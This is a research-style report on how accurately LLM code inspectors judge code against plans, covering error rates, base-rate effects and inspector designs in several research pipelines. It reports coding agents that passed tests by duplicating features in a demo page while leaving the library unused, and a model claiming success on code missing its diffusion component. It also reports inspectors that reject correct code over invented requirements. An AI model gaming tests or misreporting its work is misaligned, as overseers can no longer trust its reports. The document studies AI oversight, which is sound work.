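# How Reliably an LLM Inspector Checks Code Against a Plan, and How Its Errors Spread Through Coding Loops

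## What a code inspector decides and how its errors are counted

A code inspector is a language model that reads a written plan and a piece of code and decides whether the code does what the plan asks. In automated coding and research systems, the code it checks is written by a language model called the coder. Developers use an inspector because coders write more than people can read and sometimes depart from the plan. The inspector can err by passing code that departs from the plan or by sending back code that has nothing wrong with it.

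*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) collects 75 tasks from researchers' own working sessions. One task asks an agent to repair a stalled training run for CylindFormer, a method that matches photographs to a three-dimensional scene. The CylindFormer paper specifies a loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. It uses the L2 distance (ordinary straight-line distance) between features, with a threshold of 0.1 for pairs that should match and 1.4 for pairs that should not. Two separate attempts both got training moving again, with a nonzero loss and parameters that changed from step to step. One attempt kept the L2 distance. The other used the squared distance but left the thresholds unchanged. Thresholds of 0.1 and 1.4 on the squared distance correspond to about 0.32 and 1.18 on the distance itself, so the training now optimizes a different objective from the paper's without producing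 an error message.

The first attempt passed all 20 items on the task's checklist. The second passed 16, failing two items on the losses and two on geometry. The checklist allows a coder to rewrite the loss in an equivalent, numerically safer form, but not to replace it with a different objective. An inspector has to make the same distinction, often from one or two lines of code. The verdict does not depend on whether the altered loss made the final results worse, which Lin and colleagues did not measure.

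The plan is the written statement of what the code must do. It can be a one-sentence requirement, a specification or, as here, a request together with a paper's description of its method. A deviation is a meaningful difference between the plan and the code, which can be something the coder did differently, left out or added. Code with no deviation is conforming, even if the plan is bad. A round is one pass of writing or revising the code, followed by inspection.

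*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a collection of 635 mismatches between scientific papers and their code, counts a mismatch as meaningful only if it alters the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. It excludes default settings that a user can change from the command line, routine engineering such as a small term in a denominator for numerical stability, and ordinary bugs, on the ground that a bug has nothing to do with what the paper describes. Bugs and mismatches can be hard to tell apart. In one real case from the collection, the paper penalises negative values of a quantity, while the code clamps the wrong side and penalises positive ones. Many programmers would call that a bug, but it counts as a mismatch because the paper calls for the opposite.

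Excluding bugs from non-conformance makes less sense for a short function, because the plan specifies what the function should return and almost any bug violates that plan. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses buggy functions as its non-conforming cases. Two studies of conformance can therefore differ in which code they count as non-conforming, regardless of the models' verdicts.

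### Running, passing tests and following the plan

People often treat three questions as one: does the code run, does it pass its tests, and does it follow the plan?

The fact that code runs is the weakest evidence of the three. Both CylindFormer repairs ran. Baumgärtner and Gurevych warn that generated code can run perfectly and perform well while implementing a different method from the one in the paper. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports that research agents facing technical obstacles even drifted towards such code because it ran.

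Tests are a stricter check, but they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two production coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a web data table as a reusable library. The 222 tests ran against a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests while they worked, though they saw only test names and results. Eleven of those 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of the eleven, the demonstration page had its own copy of at least one tested feature, while the library's version was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column-resizing code in another GPT-5.5 run to confirm the finding, all 29 resizing tests still passed.

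*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) creates the same gap on purpose. It splits the specifications of software features into single requirements that code can violate independently. For each of 291 requirements, a model wrote code that violates only that requirement, and the benchmark keeps only the violations that the project's original test suite fails to catch.

Tests can also fail code that conforms. Zhong and colleagues asked coding agents to write their own executable checks for each requirement. GPT-5.6-sol's checks caught the deviating program on 81.8% of tasks, but on 23.0% they rejected a program that satisfied the requirement. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 65.3% and 20.6%. The wrongful rejections came from checks that were stricter than the requirement. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), a study of model-written changes to open-source projects,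 gives looser evidence about the reliability of tests. Its manual inspection of 212 commits showed that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code.

Code that follows its plan exactly can still crash because a package is missing, or give poor results because the plan was poor.

### Four outcomes, and a phrase with two meanings

Comparing an inspector's yes-or-no verdict with the truth gives four possible outcomes. Counting them requires an oracle, a source of correct answers independent of both the coder and the inspector. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) provides counts from a related task. GPT-5.3-Codex translated programming problems into formal specifications, and the same model then judged whether each of 527 translations was correct. An evaluator based on test cases served as the oracle. The model judged specifications rather than programs, but the same four outcomes apply.

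| | Inspector accepts | Inspector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Conforms to the plan | correct acceptance: 310 | false rejection: 26 |
| Deviates from the plan | false acceptance: 49 | correct rejection: 142 |

The usual rates all come from this table, and they differ in what they divide by:

- The false acceptance rate is the share of deviating items that the inspector passes: 49 of 191, or 26%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of conforming items that it turns away: 26 of 336, or 8%.
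- Recall is the share of real deviations that it catches, here 142 of 191, or 74%. The miss rate is the remainder, which for whole-item verdicts is the false acceptance rate under another name.
- Precision is the share of its rejections that are justified: 142 of 168, or 85%.

The rows are only as accurate as the oracle. If a wrong specification passed every test case, it would go in the top row, and a judge that rightly rejected it would be marked wrong. Without an oracle, nobody can fill in the table. Lin and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, judge the same 9,874 checklist items. The models disagreed on 715, and in 648 of those DeepSeek failed an item that Qwen passed. DeepSeek is plainly stricter, but because no human labelled the items, we can't tell whether it rejects too much or Qwen accepts too much.

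Many papers call one of the two errors a "false positive", but they differ on which one. If "positive" means correct code, a false positive is bad code that passed the check. Jin and Chen use the term this way, as do *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), which studies models that write formal conditions for a program's output, and *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025). If "positive" means a reported defect, a false positive is a report of a defect that doesn't exist. Baumgärtner and Gurevych use this meaning, as does *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025).

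Papers use "false positive" for opposite errors, which can badly mislead a reader comparing their results. *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* reports a 50% false positive rate for its multi-agent checker, where a false positive is a false rejection. Jin and Chen report a 2.44% false positive rate for GPT-4o, an older model, on a set of short Python problems, but there a false positive is a false acceptance. GPT-4o's false rejection rate in the same test was 26.2%, about half the multi-agent checker's rate, though the test sets differ. "Sensitivity" and "specificity" also swap meanings, depending on which outcome a paper counts as positive. From here on, this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" instead of "false positive" because each has only one meaning.

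### Counting pieces of code or counting deviations

The rates above treat each piece of code as one item with one verdict. A research repository can hold many deviations, so it makes more sense to count those. Baumgärtner and Gurevych did this for 20 papers with 129 verified deviations. GPT-5 reported 66 real deviations and 9 false ones, a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 51.2%. Precision has to measure false alarms here because a false rejection rate would require counting all the non-deviations that a model rightly left unmentioned, which nobody can do.

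The same inspector can look excellent under one way of counting and poor under the other. Suppose a repository has six deviations and the inspector has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It finds at least one about 98% of the time, so if a single finding is enough to reject the repository, its recall per repository is about 98%. It finds all six less than 2% of the time. Recall per repository is the relevant measure if the inspector only has to stop bad code, but a coder that has to fix the code needs the complete list and will usually get about half of it.

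The coder's measured success also depends on whether the unit is a checklist item or a whole task. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6.1-Sol, the best of seven models, satisfied 92.7% of checklist items on average but satisfied every item in only 66.2% of tasks. Using the first figure as the share of conforming code would badly overstate that share.

### A worked example, and what happens when deviations are rare

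In a hypothetical example, an inspector checks 1,000 pieces of code, of which 200 deviate from their plans. Its false acceptance rate is 10% and its false rejection rate is 30%. Jin and Chen measured similar rates, 10.3% and 34.7%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, another older model, on one set of short functions.

Of the 200 deviating pieces, the inspector accepts 20 and rejects 180. Of the 800 conforming pieces, it accepts 560 and rejects 240. It therefore accepts 580 pieces, of which 20 (3.4%) deviate, and rejects 420, of which 240 (57%) conform. Its acceptances are fairly reliable, but most of its rejections are wrong, even though it catches nine in ten deviations.

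The acceptance rate is also a misleading measure of the coder, since the inspector passed only 58% of the code when 80% conformed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a general correction for this bias when both error rates are known. In the example, subtracting the false acceptance rate from the observed acceptance rate gives 0.58 − 0.10 = 0.48. Dividing that by one minus the sum of the error rates (1 − 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.60) gives 0.80, the true share of conforming code.

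The next table keeps the inspector exactly as it is and changes only how common deviations are.

| Deviating pieces per 1,000 | Inspector accepts | Deviating among these | Inspector rejects | Conforming among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 (12.5%) | 600 | 150 (25%) |
| 200 | 580 | 20 (3.4%) | 420 | 240 (57%) |
| 50 | 670 | 5 (0.7%) | 330 | 285 (86%) |
| 10 | 694 | 1 (0.1%) | 306 | 297 (97%) |

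This is the base-rate effect. As deviations become rarer, acceptances become more reliable and rejections become much less reliable. The odds that a rejected piece really deviates equal the odds before inspection multiplied by recall divided by the false rejection rate. Here that ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. With 200 deviating pieces, a rejection raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4. With 10, it raises them from 1:99 to 3:99. Increasing recall from 90% to 100% would raise the ratio only to about 3.3, while cutting the false rejection rate from 30% to 3% would raise it to 30.

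*HALLMARK* (2026) documents the effect in language models that check papers for faulty citations. At an assumed base rate of 2%, only 4.0% of the entries that GPT-5.1 flagged would be real problems. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the figure is 9.3%, even though it caught fewer of the bad citations, because it raised far fewer false alarms. By the odds formula, GPT-5.1's ratio is about 2 and Gemini's is about 5.

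Precision also depends on the base rate of faulty code, so a published figure may not apply to a developer's own pipeline. Jin and Chen pair every task with one correct and one buggy program, so half of their code is faulty by design. That is a sensible way to measure the two error rates, but any precision computed on such a set corresponds to the first row of the table. A pipeline with a competent coder may be much closer to the last row. The base rate can also change within a project. If revisions remove deviations, each round leaves fewer to find, and the same inspector's rejections are less likely to be correct than in the round before.

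## Where research pipelines place the inspector

Developers of research pipelines often have the inspector check something other than whether the code follows the plan. Among five systems published in 2025 and 2026, one inspector looks for missing files, another reads only the lines that changed, and another can respond to a mismatch by having the plan rewritten. These choices determine which deviations an inspector could catch.

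### What the inspector reads and what it is asked

*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a machine-learning paper into a code repository. Planning agents condense the paper into a blueprint that lists the files to write, specifies each class and function, and gives the software dependencies and target results. The coder works from the blueprint and doesn't need to open the paper again.

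After the coder finishes, an Analysis Agent receives the whole repository and the blueprint. It reports empty files and any files that the blueprint lists but the repository lacks. It also has a language model score each file's quality and flag passages that are badly styled, too complex or hard to maintain. A Modification Agent then uses the report to edit the affected lines.

Very little of this tests whether the code implements the right method. A file that neatly implements the wrong loss function is present, isn't empty and may get a high quality score. The Analysis Agent sees the blueprint's formulas, so it might notice a wrong equation, but Li and colleagues don't list wrong equations as a category of issue.

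In DeepCode's next step, a Sandbox Agent checks the installation instructions against the blueprint, runs the main programs on generated test data, and patches the code whenever an error message appears. The test files are meant to exercise the core algorithms, so they could expose a wrong formula, but only if one of them covers it and fails. Neither step checks the code against the paper, so if the planning agents copied a learning rate wrongly, both would treat the wrong value as correct.

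*AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) has an inspector that checks the method much more closely. The system handles a project from literature review to finished paper. Before any coding, it splits the research idea into small concepts and pairs each one with a formula from the literature and an existing implementation. After the coder writes a first version, a Judge Agent goes through the concepts one at a time, and a Code Review Agent reads the project to see whether the code implements them. The Code Review Agent can list and open files but cannot run them. The Judge Agent returns written suggestions rather than just a yes or no. After the first experiments, a separate Experiment Analysis Agent reads the results, including plots, and proposes code changes and further experiments.

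An inspector that works from a list of concepts should notice omissions more easily, because it has to look for each item. But the list won't help it notice the omission of a concept that isn't listed.

Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026), in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, also give their auditor an itemised plan. Their system answers causal questions from observational data. One pair of agents writes a study protocol, and a further step converts it into fixed fields: the study design, the quantity to estimate, the population, the variables to adjust for, the statistical model, the assumptions and the robustness checks. The coder then writes a single Python script, which must parse and pass a quick trial run before the auditor compares it with the protocol.

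A script that passes the audit still has to run on synthetic data. The pipeline generates these data with a known true effect, which it hides from the coder. It can also generate up to three data sets that violate one of the study's assumptions, and the script's diagnostics have to detect the violation. This test is the closest any of the five systems comes to an oracle, but it isn't fully independent. Language models planned and coded the data generator from the same protocol, so a mistake in the protocol can end up in both the script and the test.

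*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gives its inspector the most direct instruction to check code against a plan. The system receives a data set, generates hypotheses about it and writes code to test them. Its Reviewer gets the experiment plan, the code, the output and another agent's analysis of the output. It must assess whether the code follows the plan "without any significant deviations" and whether the results are clear enough to interpret, even if they don't support the hypothesis. A rejection can therefore mean that the code deviated or only that the results were unclear, so the number of rejections doesn't measure how often the code deviated.

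### Inspecting a change instead of a whole program

*Pro2 Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the inspector a narrower job. The agent competes on machine-learning tasks, most of them from the competition site Kaggle. It keeps a list of problems that may be lowering its score, with candidate solutions and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each solution. To test a solution, it copies its best program so far, makes the smallest change that implements it, and measures whether the score rises by at least a target amount.

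Full experiments take a lot of compute, so before one starts, the Reviewer checks that the code change alters only one variable. Suppose the plan is to replace the loss function, and the coder also adds a new way of cropping the images. If the score then rises, nobody can tell which change was responsible, so the Reviewer should send the code back. It should allow extra changes that the planned one requires, such as a different batch size or learning rate for a new network.

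This check covers the scope of the change but not whether the coder implemented it correctly. A new loss function with a sign error still changes only one variable, so the Reviewer may accept it. The experiment will then probably miss its target, and the system will discard the branch and lower its confidence in the idea, even if the idea is good. A crash has the same effect. The system also uses the outcome to rescore untested ideas, so one false acceptance can affect which ideas it tries next.

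The published case studies also raise doubts about how strictly the Reviewer applies the rule. In a breast-cancer detection task, the first hypothesis combined higher-resolution images with focal loss, a loss function that gives more weight to hard examples. The two changes addressed separate problems on the system's list. The validation score rose from 0.2577 to 0.3514, but the experiment can't separate their effects. The next hypothesis combined a larger network with training twice as long, and the score fell to 0.0441. Chen and colleagues blame the larger network. The exception for necessary changes might cover the longer training, but it doesn't seem to cover the first combination.

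Once Pro2 Agent has finished testing ideas, it tunes the best program, and the Reviewer applies a different rule:

C(Diff(M_root, M_child)) ∩ {MODEL, ALGO, DATA} = ∅

Here M_root is the best program from the earlier stage and M_child is a tuned version of it. Diff is the set of code changes between them, and C maps those changes to the parts of the pipeline they affect. None of those parts may be the model, the algorithm or the data, so tuning may not change the network's architecture, the algorithm's design or the way the program represents its data. Permitted changes include learning-rate schedules, batch sizes, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the weights used to combine several models.

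The comparison is always with the root, not with the previous tuned version, so twenty small edits that each look harmless must still pass as one combined change. This sensibly guards against implementation drift, the gradual movement of code away from its plan.

The formula depends on C, which is the Reviewer's own judgement. Some edits are easy to classify, such as replacing the L2 distance with the squared distance in CylindFormer, which would change the algorithm. Changing the loss threshold from 1.4 to 1.2 is harder to classify, because the threshold is both a number in a settings file and part of the method that the paper specifies. If the Reviewer labels that edit as tuning, the rule allows it.

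### What a rejection triggers and when the loop stops

In the causal pipeline, a failure at any gate goes to a fixing agent. If the fixer fails five times, the coder rewrites the script from scratch. This process can repeat for 12 iterations. If the script still hasn't passed by then, the pipeline outputs the last version anyway. Girshovitz and colleagues disclose this, and their final results include both approved and unapproved scripts.

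AutoDiscovery gives its coder six attempts, and the coder retries in response to an Analyst that reads the code's output. The Analyst is instructed to report an error if no code ran or if the coder marked the run as debugging, and otherwise to summarise the findings. Its instructions don't mention comparing the code with the plan. The Reviewer sees the experiment only after the Analyst reports no error or the coder has used all six attempts.

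If the Reviewer then rejects the experiment, a Reviser writes a new plan for testing the same hypothesis, and the coder starts on that. The system allows one such revision. After a second rejection, it moves on to the next experiment, as it does after an approval. The Reviewer never sends the code back with instructions to follow the original plan. When the coder deviates from a plan, the process can therefore end with code that conforms to a different one. A false rejection can also replace a plan that the coder had carried out correctly.

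Pro2 Agent's Reviewer can approve the change, request a revision from the coder, or request a fallback, which abandons the attempt and leads the system to adjust its course. The coder revises until the Reviewer approves or the system falls back. Chen and colleagues give no maximum number of revisions, so the practical limit is the total budget of 24 or 48 hours, and every unnecessary revision uses time that could have gone to an experiment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also checks the coder's work every ten steps.

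AI-Researcher first tests a prototype, usually for one or two passes through the data or on a small subset. The coder revises the prototype in response to the inspector's suggestions before the project moves to full experiments. After "multiple" unsuccessful refinements, the system labels the project unfeasible. DeepCode has no comparable exchange between its static inspector and the coder. Its Modification Agent applies fixes, and the repository then goes to the sandbox, where the loop continues until the code runs or an unspecified limit is reached.

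| System | Inspector's model | Whole code or diff | Code only or outputs too | Limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | One main model per run; none named separately for the inspector | Whole repository | Code only; another agent runs it | One static check, then sandbox repairs up to an unspecified limit |
| Pro2 Agent | Same as the coder: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Diff | Code only, before the full experiment | None stated; 24 or 48 hours in total |
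| AI-Researcher | One model family per run; none named separately for the inspector | Whole project | Code first, results later | "Multiple" attempts |
| AutoDiscovery | Same as the coder: GPT-4o or o4-mini | Whole script | Code, output and analysis | One rewrite of the plan, with six coding attempts per plan |
| Causal pipeline | Same as the coder: Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | Code at the audit; a later gate checks outputs | 12 iterations, with up to five repairs in each |

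Where the developers name the inspector's model, it is the same model the coder uses. The inspector has a different prompt and sometimes different tools, but it may misread an ambiguous plan in the same way as the coder.

### What happens without the inspector

The cleanest way to measure an inspector's contribution is to remove the inspector and change nothing else. None of the five systems has a published test that does exactly this.

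Li and colleagues come closest with DeepCode, but they removed the static inspector and the sandbox together. On three papers, adding both back raised scores from 0.69–0.81 to 0.73–0.84, a relative gain of 3.7–6.5%. Together they mainly corrected misspelled variable names, missing dependencies and wrong command-line arguments. A sandbox would find most of these by running the code, so the static inspector may have contributed very little. The gain is also small compared with the variation between runs. Three runs of the full system on one of the same papers scored 0.734, 0.800 and 0.626.

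Girshovitz and colleagues ran the causal pipeline on 33 studies, once with a precisely worded question and once with a vague one. They counted the scripts that failed outright or left out the estimate's standard error or confidence interval. For comparison, they had the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, write a script directly from each question, with no protocol or audit.

| Script | Failed or incomplete, precise question | Failed or incomplete, vague question |
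|---|---|---|
| First draft | 15 of 33 | 19 of 33 |
| After the audit | 10 of 33 | 13 of 33 |
| Final version | 10 of 33 | 12 of 33 |
| Written directly, no audit | 7 of 33 | 5 of 33 |

Nearly all the improvement had come by the end of the audit stage. The fixing agent was also editing the scripts, so this doesn't prove that the auditor caused the improvement. A fairer test would give the fixing agent the same number of attempts without the auditor's comments. The directly written scripts failed less often than the final audited ones and cost about 15 cents each, while the full pipeline cost about $12 to $13 per run.

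These failures are also different from deviations from the protocol. A script that runs and reports an interval may have ignored half of the protocol. Some intervals are missing because the pipeline raised a legitimate concern, such as a needed variable that was absent from the data. Withholding an estimate may then have been the right decision, but it still counts as a failure.

The published comparisons for the other systems vary something other than the inspector. Chen and colleagues removed or froze Pro2 Agent's list of problems and solutions, which cut its medal rate on 22 tasks from 89.4% to as low as 56.1%, but they did not test the system without its Reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues compared ways of searching for hypotheses, using the same agents to write and review the code in every version. The six research questions that Tang and colleagues set for AI-Researcher cover the quality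 of its code and papers and the effect of changing the model. None covers removing the Advisor, their name for the group of inspecting agents.

### How often the inspectors are wrong

The papers on DeepCode, Pro2 Agent and the causal pipeline report no error rate for their inspectors. Agarwal and colleagues report a human check, in which two annotators examined 175 experiments from a single data set and judged that the code followed the plan in 98% of them. The annotators almost always agreed with each other.

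This is weak evidence that the Reviewer's error rate is 2%, because the annotators also wrote the paper and may not have seen the code. The main text mentions code among the sampled material, but the appendix says the annotators saw the plan, the analysis and a summary of the review. If they relied on the Reviewer's summary, they could easily have repeated its mistakes.

The 98% also combines the coder's performance with the Reviewer's. In a hypothetical pipeline that keeps only the code its inspector accepts, if the coder deviates from the plan 2% of the time and the inspector catches nothing, 2% of the accepted code deviates. If the coder instead deviates 10% of the time, and the inspector catches 80% of the deviations and never rejects conforming code, then out of 1,000 programs the inspector accepts 900 that conform and 20 that don't, so 2.2% of the accepted code deviates. Checking only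 the finished code would barely distinguish the useless inspector from the fairly good one.

Tang and colleagues measured how faithfully AI-Researcher's finished code implemented its research ideas. With Claude models, the average score was 2.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, and field averages ranged from 2.20 for recommendation systems to 3.22 in the best field. The overall average is below the scale's midpoint of 3, although they describe it as above the median threshold. The system had reported 93.8% of these projects as complete, so projects reported as complete were often far from correct.

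An Advisor Agent wrote a report on each implementation's problems, and a Judge Agent turned the report into a score. The Advisor Agent was the same kind of inspector that had guided the coder, so a deviation it tends to overlook could go unmentioned during development and unpenalised in the score.

In one obvious failure in AI-Researcher, GPT-4o had to build a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that combines a diffusion model with a transformer network. It reported success, but its code contained an ordinary Vision Transformer and no diffusion model. Clarifying the instructions several times didn't help. GPT-4o could write a diffusion model when asked for one on its own, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included both parts when given the same prompts. Tang and colleagues report the coder's claim but not the Advisor's verdict, so the Advisor may have missed the omission, or it may have reported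 it to a coder that failed to act.

### Why a final score cannot show that the plan was followed

Pro2 Agent won medals on 70.7% of 75 competition tasks in 24 hours and on 76.0% in 48 hours. This is good evidence that it can build competitive models, but it barely tests how well its Reviewer enforces the single-variable rule. A medal depends only on how well the program's predictions match the hidden answers, so if the coder makes an unplanned change that improves the predictions, the score goes up and the system keeps the change.

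Better conformance can even lower the score. In some runs of the causal pipeline, the auditor enforced protocol requirements that made the script more rigorous but made the benchmark's estimate harder to reach within 12 iterations. Judged only by agreement with the benchmark, the auditor would appear to have done harm in those runs.

DeepCode's final score is more informative, because the criteria come from the papers DeepCode reproduces. The benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, breaks 20 machine-learning papers into detailed requirements developed with the papers' authors. A judge based on o3-mini reads the finished code and passes or fails it on each requirement, and the score is a weighted average of these results. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepCode scored 73.5%, so the judge found about a quarter of the requirements, by weight, unmet, even though the code had already been through DeepCode's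 own verification.

That figure still can't be converted into a miss rate for DeepCode's inspector, because it combines three possible sources of error. The planning agents may have left a requirement out of the blueprint, so the inspector couldn't check for it. The coder may have departed from the blueprint without the inspector flagging it, which would be a miss by the inspector. Or the o3-mini judge may have failed correct code.

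Separating them would require each code version the inspector saw, its verdict on that version, and a label from a person or a trusted test indicating whether the version followed the plan. The causal pipeline already saves a complete audit trail with every script, so its developers could label a sample of past verdicts without running the system again.

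## Judging one function against a written requirement

Short functions have the labels that research pipelines lack. Programming benchmarks contain hundreds of small tasks, each with a written requirement, a reference solution and tests. Researchers can show a model a requirement and one version of the code, ask whether the code meets it, and compare the answer with the label.

At its best, an LLM inspector judges a function correctly, explains the fault and fixes it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), a study of six models from late 2026, describes one such case from QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms with known bugs. The function should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but it passes the remainder in the wrong position when it calls itself. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected the function, traced gcd(35, 21) to gcd(14, 21) and noted that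 the next call repeats the same arguments. It then moved the remainder, and the repaired function returned 7.

Jin and Chen had earlier measured how often models correctly judge a function against a written requirement, and how often they reject code that works. They used 737 tasks: 164 from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP (both sets of short Python problems) and the 40 from QuixBugs. Each task had a correct and a buggy version. Five models each judged every version without running it.

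Jin and Chen told the models to act as senior software engineers who specialise in code review. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. Another also asked for an explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code. The table gives false rejection / false acceptance rates on HumanEval, in percent.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
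|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0 | 73.2 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |

When asked for a verdict alone, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. On MBPP, the false rejection rate was higher for every model and prompt, reaching 87.9% for GPT-4o with the longest prompt. False acceptances were more common on QuixBugs, where Mistral passed 40% of the buggy programs when asked only for a verdict.

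### How the prompt changes strictness

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o's false acceptances of buggy programs on HumanEval fell from four to zero, but its false rejections rose from 43 to 120 out of 164.

That is a poor tradeoff for most pipelines. If 20% of the code deviates from its plan, about 48% of GPT-4o's rejections would be correct with the verdict-only prompt, compared with about 25% with the longest prompt. If an inspector rejected code at random, 20% of its rejections would be correct.

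The effect varied between models. Asking for an explanation made Gemini and Mistral slightly less strict on HumanEval, and Mistral then passed more than twice as many buggy programs. Both became stricter when the prompt also asked for a fix. Farrag calculates that the longest prompt raised the average false rejection rate across all five models and three benchmarks from 41.9% to 60.7%, and lowered the average false acceptance rate from 11.5% to 7.9%.

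Jin and Chen attribute the change to over-correction, in which a model that has to explain and repair a fault tends to treat the code as faulty. The prompt may encourage this, because its remaining steps apply only if the model answers "no".

These prompts asked for the verdict first, so the models explained a decision they had already written down. Reasoning before deciding can have the opposite effect. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested this on 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The standard format put the verdict before the reason. When Mahmud reversed the order and told the models to trace the circuit step by step, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for three models that normally gave short answers. GPT-4.1 went from 70% to 86%. Most of the gain came from fewer false rejections.

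Mahmud then tested the two changes separately. Putting the reason first, with no instruction to trace the circuit, raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Keeping the verdict first and adding the instruction tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by a point. In 15 responses in the standard format, the model gave a verdict and then an explanation that supported the opposite one. Gemma 4, for instance, approved a module and then explained that it computed XOR where the specification asked for XNOR. With the reason first, the models got all 15 cases right.

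An earlier paper gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested two prompts that no longer asked for a fix and put the analysis before the verdict. One had the model list the requirement's obligations and check each in turn. The other had it describe what the program should do and what the code does, then compare the two. The comparison prompt cut GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval from 47.6% to 14.6%. The obligations prompt cut it to 28.0%, but raised it from 36.3% to 51.7% on MBPP.

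This experiment used only correct code, so a prompt that made the model approve everything would have scored perfectly. GPT-4o's starting false rejection rate on HumanEval also differed between papers. It was 47.6% in the 2025 paper and 26.2% in the 2026 one, although both used a verdict-only prompt. The later paper took its HumanEval programs from a different collection, which may explain part of the gap. A false rejection rate measured with one setup therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate with another.

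### The reasons given for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by main complaint. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without naming an input on which the code would fail. It invented a requirement in 14.1%, claimed there was a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to") in 13.2%, and misread the requirement in 11.7%. Complaints about style, speed or numerical precision were rare.

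Invented requirements are particularly harmful in a loop. If the coder follows one, it adds something the plan doesn't require, so the inspector's mistake makes conforming code deviate from the plan. Mahmud found the same problem in models reviewing hardware code. They rejected correct modules over latency or reset conventions that weren't in the specification, and over legal language features that they mistook for errors.

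Jin and Chen suggest making the inspector cite the clause that the code violates and give an input that produces the wrong output. This seems sensible because a developer can check both. They didn't test the suggestion as a prompt, but they built a filter that runs the model's proposed fix against tests, and the filter reversed many of the false rejections.

### Correct rejections with the wrong cause

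An inspector can also correctly reject buggy code but misdescribe the bug. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the explanation for each correct rejection with the benchmark's labels for the bug's symptom and type. The explanations matched the symptom, such as a wrong output, in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the type in only 38% to 75%.

Models identified the bug type 81% of the time when the code was missing logic, but when it contained superfluous logic, 55% of their explanations named a different type. A coder that acts on an explanation wrongly reporting a missing step will probably add one, even if the right fix is to delete something.

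The finding is weaker than it first looks, though. In Jin and Chen's own example of a wrong cause, a digit-counting function loops until the number equals 12. The model quoted that condition and explained that the loop should continue until the number reaches 0, which is correct and would let a coder fix the bug easily. The explanation still counted as a mismatch because the model classified the problem as missing logic, while the benchmark labeled it a wrong value.

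Farrag used a more useful test, checking whether the explanation pointed to the part of the program containing the bug. According to model judges, it did in 99.5% of 3,643 correct rejections. The judges had also passed a control test in which some explanations blamed a line that didn't contain the bug. The proposed fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of cases, or 85.1% on the two most thorough test suites. Farrag's models were newer, so some of the difference from Jin and Chen's result may be real progress. But for short functions, the rate of mismatched bug types clearly overstates how often the coder would get useless advice.

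Weaker models sometimes reject bad code for the wrong reason. Mahmud audited 1,309 correct rejections of Verilog modules and found that 94% named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed a valid Verilog construct and never mentioned the reset. A coder following that advice would rewrite a correct line and leave the bug in place.

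Suggested fixes are riskier when the inspector has wrongly rejected correct code, because there is no bug to fix. Farrag ran 406 fixes that models had proposed for programs labelled correct, and 17.5% of them failed the tests or didn't run. The share rose to 28.9% (35 of 121 fixes) after excluding programs that later turned out to have real defects. A coder that applied every such fix would break working code fairly often.

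An LLM inspector's verdict sometimes contradicts its explanation. In Jin and Chen's study, 93% of GPT-4o's contradictory responses were rejections paired with an explanation of why the code was fine. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, 88% of the contradictory responses were approvals paired with a description of faults. In such cases, a pipeline that reads only the verdict and a coder that reads only the explanation would take opposite actions.

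### Judges that approve almost everything

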